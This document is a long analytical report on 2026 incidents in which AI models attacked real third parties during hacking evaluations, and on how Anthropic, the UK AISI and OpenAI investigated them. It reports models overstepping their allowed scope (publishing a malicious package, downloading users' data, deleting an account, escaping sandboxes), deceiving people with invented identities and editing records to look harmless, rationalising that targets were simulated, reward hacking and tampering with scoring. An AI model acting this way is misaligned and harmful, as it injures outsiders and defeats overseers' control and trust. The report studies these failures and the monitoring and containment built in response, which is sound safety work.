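To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1% of actions according to Anthropic. It described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and didn't address the question in 27%. Three cases would be far less than 1% of the almost 1,900 actions in the full run, so the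 percentages presumably come from a smaller set.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies hadn't been told in a prompt that there was no internet, and they were answering a direct question, while the original model mentioned the subject only when it came up. A careful reader who trusted the prompt would also have called fewer of the results real.

But a careful reader would have grown less sure as the evidence mounted. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation. Ten independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would reduce those odds to about even. The clues in this run weren't fully independent, but there were many more than ten.

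Mythos 5 instead became more certain that nothing was real. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model settled on the package, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

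Part of this decline may be an artifact of how the software compacts long transcripts. When a transcript gets too long for the model to process, the software replaces older material with a summary. The share dropped to nearly zero after the first compaction and rose back to about 40% after the second, so the answers seem to depend partly on what the summaries included.

The model's answers also contradicted each other. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to 2% or less, though nothing had changed except that someone had challenged it.

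Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13% otherwise). This could mean the model held back its doubts when it expected people to read its answers. However, Anthropic found that the wording of a question generally affected the answers, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

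### Whether a different belief would have changed its actions

Anthropic next reran Mythos 5 for five turns from two early points in the transcript: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. Anthropic edited the evidence to make the environment look more real in some reruns, for example by adding genuine certificate details, and more fake in others.

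At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns with the realistic evidence, compared with about 11% without it. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. In one case it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The model's behavior changed only when Anthropic stated unambiguously that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. In reruns with that line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

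These results are the strongest evidence of recklessness. A model that went ahead only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation should have become more careful as it grew less sure. Mythos 5 stopped only when it was nearly certain that it was not in a simulation, even though the harm would have fallen on outsiders.

The reruns are less informative about whether the model expected to hurt anyone. When Anthropic asked about real-world impact at the end of the reruns, the model acknowledged it in 17% of answers after realistic evidence and 10% in unedited reruns, with overlapping margins of error. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a study of a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In the study's simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly,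 that an attack would harm real people.

Anthropic suspects momentum was part of the problem. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder to stay within scope came last, but in 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It thinks momentum may also have affected how the models read new evidence.

All these reruns started from a transcript in which the model had already left the exercise, and a Claude model simulated the results of any further actions. The reruns are more useful for learning what would have changed the attack than for estimating how often an attack would begin.

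### The research model's lucky stop

The internal research model investigated much more thoroughly than Mythos 5. It spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some of the other evidence was misleading. For example, a well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies came back suspiciously fast.

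Even so, the model favored the conclusion that let it continue. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original had judged that only 31% did. When Anthropic replayed the debate, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its mistake wasn't a fluke. When questioned afterward, it always admitted at least some bias, which Mythos 5 was much less willing to do.

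In July, Anthropic cited this model's decision to stop as a reason for optimism. It later reran the transcript from the point where the model recognized a real company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The model never stopped when Anthropic gave the company a fictional name, and always stopped when Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that the company was real.

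The real name therefore made some difference, but the outcome still depended heavily on chance. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

In another rerun, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. The model attacked none of the targets, but it always started looking for others that might be simulated. This suggests that it might have attacked someone even if it had judged the first evidence correctly. As long as it couldn't give up the task, it would have had repeated chances to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

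### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Biased reasoning about simulations doesn't explain the attack on the chat company. When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7 at various points in its attack, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorization. Its usual theory was that the exercise's organizers had made an arrangement with the company.

Opus 4.7 hardly ever checked this theory. In reruns of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. Yet when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that it had no permission.

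Anthropic then tested the two questions separately. When it added a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system in about 67% of reruns, almost the same rate as without the record. But with the notice denying access, the model did little except read data, and the operator's firmer note stopped it completely.

These results make Opus 4.7 look easier to correct than Mythos 5, but they don't excuse what it did. When asked to choose among explanations of what it was attacking, the model gave an average probability of 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise, yet it still downloaded the users' data and deleted an account.

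The Opus 4.6 checkpoint seems to have made a similar assumption. It treated the machines as part of the exercise 87% of the time. Its written reasoning never described the environment as simulated or raised the question of permission. Anthropic didn't run the same resampling experiments on this case.

### How far to trust the methods

Most of these findings depend on what the models wrote during the run or in answer to questions. Anthropic says it trusts these two kinds of evidence most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But models don't always write down what influences them, and the July diagnosis went wrong because Anthropic took the models' reasoning at face value.

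Training on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), can make the problem worse, and Anthropic tries to avoid it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this by accident in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The figure doesn't apply to the four models in the incidents, but it is a reason not to treat any Claude model's reasoning as a plain record of its motives.

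The percentages may also be inaccurate because Anthropic relied on AI graders to classify most of the models' outputs and couldn't check them all by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, which examine the numerical activity inside a model and so do not rely on the model's own statements. A natural language autoencoder turns this activity into a short description in ordinary language. The template lens measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

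Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The second tool found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions in the text) than in similar passages (8.2%).

This evidence is weak because the descriptions can be invented and the difference in the second result is small. Anthropic also found signs of rationalization in 4% of the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. But it notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so a tool that described it as "building a justification for continuing" may just have been describing the text. The resampling results are the main evidence against Mythos 5, and the case would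 be much the same without the interpretability work.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause. It first built 12 simulated situations that tended to provoke biased reasoning, ran each five times on every model, and had an AI grader score the results from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

The decline over time that Anthropic describes wasn't steady. Mythos 5 scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which averaged about 2.4, but slightly better than most older models, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 stands out much more in tests of what a model does than in this test of how it reasons, which suggests that biased reasoning alone doesn't explain its behavior.

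The improvement in the newest models is somewhat more convincing because Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it couldn't have tuned Opus 5 to do well on this test.

Anthropic also searched its reinforcement learning records and found milder examples in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. In the most common kind, the model argued that a violation was acceptable because the automatic checks wouldn't detect it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated, which closely resembles the PyPI incident.

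These episodes clustered in tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Some of the tasks were faulty and couldn't be solved, so the model guessed passwords, reset other accounts or made up data. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, which was true. But the habit becomes dangerous if the model can't reliably tell a sandbox from the real world.

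Because the rates didn't rise during training, Anthropic concludes that its training wasn't obviously rewarding the behavior. That is reasonable, but training could still have contributed. An occasional reward could sustain the behavior without making it more common, and the classifiers could only detect excuses that the model wrote down. The training rates also predict later behavior poorly. In the computer-use tasks, Opus 5 used the simulation excuse slightly more often late in training than Mythos 5 did, yet Opus 5 scored much better on the later test.

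### Repairing the training environments

Anthropic thinks the most likely cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. If a task is impossible to solve honestly but its scoring is easy to exploit, training rewards the model for finding a way around the rules. A model that learns to do this might also look for a way around the limits of a hacking test.

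Anthropic had been working on this problem for months before it discovered the intrusions. Anthropic says that in February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments.

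By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to them. It rebuilt the software behind them, required rewards and environments to follow a common specification, and added protections against accidental training on written reasoning. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or setup errors. Each had to be repaired and pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

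The freeze began before Anthropic discovered the intrusions in July and August, so it wasn't a response to them. Some faulty environments also went undetected. By the end of August, Anthropic was tightening the rules for when reviewers can dismiss a warning. In September, it reported that it had renewed its work on removing environments that encourage misbehavior.

### The model trained on 80 flawed environments

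To see what reward hacking could do to a model, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real but flawed environments of its own. A model had exploited each one during training, or reviewers had found it to be exploitable. Anthropic compared the trained model with the same model before this training and with several publicly available models.

The retrained model tried hard to get high scores, even by harmful means. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and third-party systems, and tampered with Anthropic's scoring. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. None of the comparison models misbehaved as much.

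In September, Anthropic tested a reward-hacking variant of Opus 4.8 in a simplified simulation of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The challenge could not be solved honestly, and notes from other agents explained how to carry out the attack. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including Mythos 5, never attacked.

These experiments are good evidence that flawed training can cause serious misconduct, because the August comparison used the same model before and after the training. They are weaker evidence about the Claude intrusions, because training concentrated on 80 flawed environments is very different from training on a production mix in which most environments presumably work. And if reward hacking had affected Mythos 5 in the same way, one might have expected it to attack the simulated Hugging Face at least occasionally.

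Anthropic hypothesizes that the incidents were "at least partially related" to flaws it had failed to remove, but it doesn't think cheating in training is the sole cause. The repairs still seem worthwhile, since rewarding cheating on impossible tasks is bad training whether or not it led to these break-ins.

### The training left out of Mythos 5

Besides removing bad lessons, Anthropic trains models on alignment environments, which teach them to respect limits. For example, Anthropic might take an ordinary task, add a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This training is relevant to the intrusions because three of the four began after a model got stuck.

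Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5, but it wasn't sure they worked, and some weak evidence suggested they made the model lazier. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these environments and one without. The second version also had a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the environments out was a mistake. It no longer thinks the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness, and believes removing them probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

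A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it on a broader set of alignment environments. On the 10-point scale for biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained on the broader set about 2.8.

The experiment used more environments than Anthropic had ready at the time, so it doesn't show how much the early ones would have helped. It also measured reasoning in 12 simulated situations, and nobody can know whether the other version of Mythos 5 would have published the package. But the extra training roughly doubled the improvement over the midway copy, a better result than Anthropic has reported for any other remedy for biased reasoning.

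The original decision is understandable given what Anthropic knew, but its tests couldn't distinguish a real decline from random variation, while employees could easily tell which version they preferred. Anthropic has promised not to accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models, but it hasn't said how large a decline would outweigh usability.

### Replicating the behavior in newer models

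Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. An AI auditor set up the scenario and simulated the outside world. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution was outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted in how many of 150 runs a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

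A second scenario used ordinary coding work that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempted sandbox escape during coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
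| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than any other model in the hacking scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved greatly on it but did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which had broken into real systems. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too precisely from these results. Still, the results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was an outlier than that each generation is safer in hacking tests.

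The coding results show clearer progress. They also qualify Anthropic's view that the behavior seen in the intrusions is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Several models tried to cross the boundary in ordinary coding tasks, though only when Anthropic had made the tasks impossible to complete any other way.

### Why the simulated results may not carry over

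The auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, which probably inflated the rates, and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers give Claude impossible tasks or unclear permissions. For both reasons, 33% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would do serious harm in a real hacking test.

A more basic problem is that models in these tests are right when they conclude that they are in a simulation. Mythos 5 had described at least part of the situation as fake in every run in which it did severe harm. In 76% of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

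Recognizing a test could bias the results in either direction. A model may do things it would never do to a real company because it thinks nothing is real, which would make the tests too pessimistic, or it may be unusually careful because it suspects it is being tested, which would make them too optimistic. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed they were being evaluated.

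The simulation excuse shouldn't reassure anyone much, though, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says it knows it is being tested.

### New tests before release

Anthropic had not detected the problem with Mythos 5 in its usual pre-release testing. At launch, it described the model's level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the later simulations, severe harm occurred in 82% of Mythos 5's runs and 39% of Opus 4.8's. Anthropic explains that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope.

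Anthropic now includes the capture-the-flag, sandbox-escape and Hugging Face scenarios in its standard pre-release testing. It is also adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns, more tasks that are impossible, and groups of agents working together. Long runs may be especially important because Mythos 5's answers changed during its attack.

The system card for Mythos 5.1 shows that the wider testing still has a lot to cover. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated audit sessions on the model, but listed long runs, impossible tasks and the realism of its simulations among the possible blind spots. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits, but it accepted claims of permission that it couldn't verify about as readily as Mythos 5. That is worrying because Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission in an earlier incident.

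The system card also reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the case as low severity. But the same model had never attempted an escape in the simulated coding scenario, so a score of zero there does not guarantee that a model will stay inside its sandbox elsewhere.

Independent testing before release could have helped check the improvement, but the UK AI Security Institute did not get to do this for Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

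## How other testers responded to similar incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in late July. OpenAI, Meta and Google also found that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Irregular's open connections explain the cases at Meta and Google, but not AISI's case or the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Those two incidents show what could still go wrong after Anthropic and Irregular closed every connection left open by mistake.

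### How AISI found and stopped the attack

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

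In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, compared with roughly one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched in July. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Anthropic's figure covers several models, and in many of those runs the model may never have looked for an internet connection, whereas AISI gave every model one. Still, AISI's result suggests that overstepping isn't rare when Mythos 5 has a hard task and open internet access.

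In the worst run, Mythos 5 found that a server in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub, a platform where developers share code. According to *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), the model planned to plant malware in the project the server used, so that the server would download it. The project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted the code and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

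AISI's security team noticed the incident on the morning of July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

That was much faster than the months it took Anthropic (the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25), but AISI was partly lucky. The model had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had allowed internet access, so an ordinary connection might not have stood out. AISI's intervention also doesn't seem to have ended the worst run. Deutscher quotes Anthropic as writing that the model was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its token budget and the run stopped.

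It is also unclear whether Anthropic warned AISI. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on July 23 and identified the PyPI intrusion on Friday, July 24, the day before Mythos 5 began acting against outsiders in AISI's test. Anthropic doesn't run AISI's tests, but it could have told the institute that this model had just published a malicious package. AISI mentioned no such warning in its August account. A warning that Friday might have led AISI to close the connection over the weekend.

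### Cleaning up and explaining the incident

AISI told GitHub what had happened, worked with the company to remove what the model had left behind, notified the users Mythos 5 had interacted with, and contacted other affected parties. This took a week, and AISI published its account on August 4.

The cleanup also served to keep later agents from building on earlier agents' work. One agent had posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Opus 4.7 had come across similar traces in the chat company's user list, though nobody has shown that it used them. If runs can build on each other, testers can't treat them as separate experiments, and a harmful run may make the next one worse.

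AISI partly blamed its own choices. It hadn't told the models to avoid outside systems or social engineering (tricking people into helping with an attack). In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the prompt error can't fully explain what happened. None of the models tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

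Some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI doesn't sell models, so that suspicion doesn't easily apply to its report.

### A nine-week pause in the riskiest tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing that week. The pause had lasted about nine weeks, compared with at most 39 days for Anthropic's external evaluations. A long pause was probably easier for AISI because it has no product to release, but it needs results in time to advise the government and developers about new models.

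Before restarting, AISI made three changes it had promised in August. It tightened its control over internet access, so staff now have to justify giving it to a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this access is no longer standard. AISI also introduced monitoring that should be able to flag or block an action during a run. Finally, it revised how it designs evaluations and planned extra checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, much like the validation Anthropic asks of its partners. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on cyber defense, supported the work, which AISI described as only a first phase.

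AISI continued some testing in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 28, 2026) describes a pre-release test of an OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on, as Mythos 5 tried to do through GitHub. AISI used a tool called Petri, in which another AI model makes up the result of every action the tested model takes, so the tested model can't reach a real system.

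This method is about as safe as a test of hacking behavior can be, but the results are harder to interpret. In AISI's later analysis, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs contained reasoning that correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. A model may behave differently in such runs than it would on a real network. AISI therefore still needs realistic ranges, especially to measure what a model can do.

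AISI was publishing range results again by December. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. AISI probably tested at least the newer model after the restart. If so, the new controls haven't kept a strong model from showing its ability.

### What the two October reports concluded

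On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer. They shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. But AISI designed its own experiments and studied a different incident from the ones at Irregular, so its report is the best outside check so far on Anthropic's September diagnosis.

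Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI started from the summary the test software had written to replace older parts of the transcript. They stopped just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

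An explicit prohibition therefore stopped Mythos 5 in 88% of runs, close to the 90% Anthropic got with its reminder about scope. Facts about the victim worked less well. In Anthropic's experiments, a blunt statement that the target was live on the public internet had at least stopped the original upload, but the facts AISI added made no difference to the attack rate, possibly because the edited summary still contained the model's earlier claims, which the new facts contradicted. AISI also put the prohibition in a summary, whereas a tester would normally put it in the instructions.

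The study also supports Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the test's designers, but a human developer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that every instance pointed toward a simulated maintainer. Random mistakes would presumably have sometimes pointed the other way. Mythos 5 also made these mistakes more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

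Anthropic first responded in August, saying the incident called for a wider discussion of how to test more capable agents safely, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. Its own account in October was harsher and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's focus had shifted from the test to the model, as it had over the summer with its own incidents. It again suspected momentum, in which the model treats its past actions and summaries as signs that its approach has approval.

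### Other models in AISI's simulations

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the problem was limited to Mythos 5. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
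| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 again did worst, but the newer Claude models look far better in AISI's results than in Anthropic's simulations, where Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 each did something severely harmful in about a third of runs. The measures differ, since AISI counted only the last stage of one type of attack, while Anthropic counted several kinds of serious harm in a challenge with no legitimate solution. Even so, such a wide gap is a good reason not to treat either set of figures as a measure of how often these models would misbehave in an ordinary test.

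AISI was also cautious about crediting the improvement to better training, a point on which it and Anthropic disagree. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models raised this suspicion much more often. They may have held back because they expected someone to grade their restraint. The reasons the models gave for not attacking are some evidence that training helped. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles such as failing to get an email account. But a model that suspects an alignment test would also be likely to cite harm or scope, so these reasons don't settle whether training caused the improvement.

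### OpenAI after Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown software flaw, and OpenAI didn't notice the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cites The Verge.

OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes these restrictions and the slowdown in training that followed.

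As part of the slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behavior and its own safeguards. Many other workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems when OpenAI published the post.

OpenAI's training pause had at least two causes, though press reports often presented it as a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and eWeek called the breach the trigger. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also concluded on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model that wasn't involved in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that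 level, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. OpenAI's policy called for pausing development once a model crossed that threshold. The restrictions on the research clusters are therefore the clearest response to the breach itself.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced its own RL pause of several weeks, which had therefore probably begun before the article appeared. Anthropic may have seen a difference between the two pauses, but the article would have given readers the wrong impression of Anthropic's training that month.

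OpenAI did more to improve isolation than close the flaw its models used. It now requires stronger sandboxes for software that runs model-written code, and has added controls between riskier work and the internet. These are designed so that compromising one workload or shared service shouldn't be enough to get out. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and has its models continuously attack the boundaries. These measures make sense after an escape through an unknown flaw, because a developer can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about but can make any single flaw less useful.

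### OpenAI's 30-minute alerts

Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor some runs with tools. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and flag anything suspicious for a more thorough automated investigation.

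OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause therefore depends on people responding and following the rule.

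A 30-minute response delay would have been too long to stop the attack on the chat company. The incident runs at Anthropic took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If Opus 4.7 spaced its roughly 2,070 actions evenly, the approximately 25 actions between finding the real company and downloading its users' addresses took between 7 and 25 minutes. Anthropic's blocking monitor should do better against a fast attack if it recognizes the action as part of one.

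On the other hand, false alarms do less harm when people decide how to respond. A mistaken alert takes half an hour of several people's time, whereas a monitor that blocks by mistake ruins a long test. The two methods can also be combined, for example by blocking any new outside connection immediately and leaving less clear cases to people.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, which might tempt developers to read only a sample. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave no catch rate or false-alarm rate for its new system in its August announcement.

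### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed a similar incident in September, and The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

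Irregular was involved in both cases and attributed them to the same issue as the Claude intrusions, so "breakout" is probably the wrong word for what Gemini did.

The cases suggest that the intrusions weren't peculiar to Claude. Models from different developers, with different training, used the same kind of opening to attack real companies. In July, Anthropic partly blamed the setup, and these cases support that explanation. They don't explain why some models held back far more often than others in Anthropic's reruns.

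### Incidents without an open connection left by mistake

The network checks that could have prevented the Claude intrusions would have detected no problem in AISI's test, where the connection was working as intended. They would probably have detected none in OpenAI's either, because the weakness was an unknown software flaw rather than a wrong setting.

A partner that gets Anthropic's exception for evaluations that need the internet is in much the same position as AISI was in July. If the partner's network controls let the model reach a site like GitHub, only an instruction and a monitor protect the site's users, and Mythos 5 has ignored an explicit instruction in some simulated runs. A safer arrangement would let the model download tools but not create accounts, post messages or upload code. This would still leave some risk, because a model can sometimes send data out through a connection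 meant only for downloads.

OpenAI's case shows that testing a sandbox with the model it is meant to hold can miss flaws, even in a long trial. A later model may also find flaws that the tested model never would. Repeating the trial for each model helps, but testers also need to limit what a model can reach if it escapes.

Containment may also need to become stronger. In AISI's simulations, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is uncertain because the model was aware of the simulation, and the rate fell in newer Claude models. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that when practical obstacles are a model's main reason for not attacking, a more capable successor may overcome them. AISI (2026) concluded in its October post that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

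The measures below are the main ones each organization took. Meta's and Google's cases had the same route to the internet as Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI, after Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Connections open by mistake in Irregular's environments | Access that AISI gave on purpose | An unknown software flaw that the models exploited |
| Pause | All cyber evaluations from July 23, external ones for at most 39 days; higher-risk RL for several weeks | Highest-risk cyber evaluations for about nine weeks | Frontier-model runs with code execution or internet tools; RL on the latest models for two weeks; largest planned RL run still on hold on August 18 |
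| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes; for partners, no internet by default and a check before every evaluation | Tighter network controls; staff must justify internet access | Stronger sandboxes; network controls meant to withstand a single compromise |
| Monitoring | Blocks a flagged action, ends the run and alerts a person | Watches runs live and can flag or block actions | Pages staff, who should pause the activity if they can't rule out a violation within 30 minutes |
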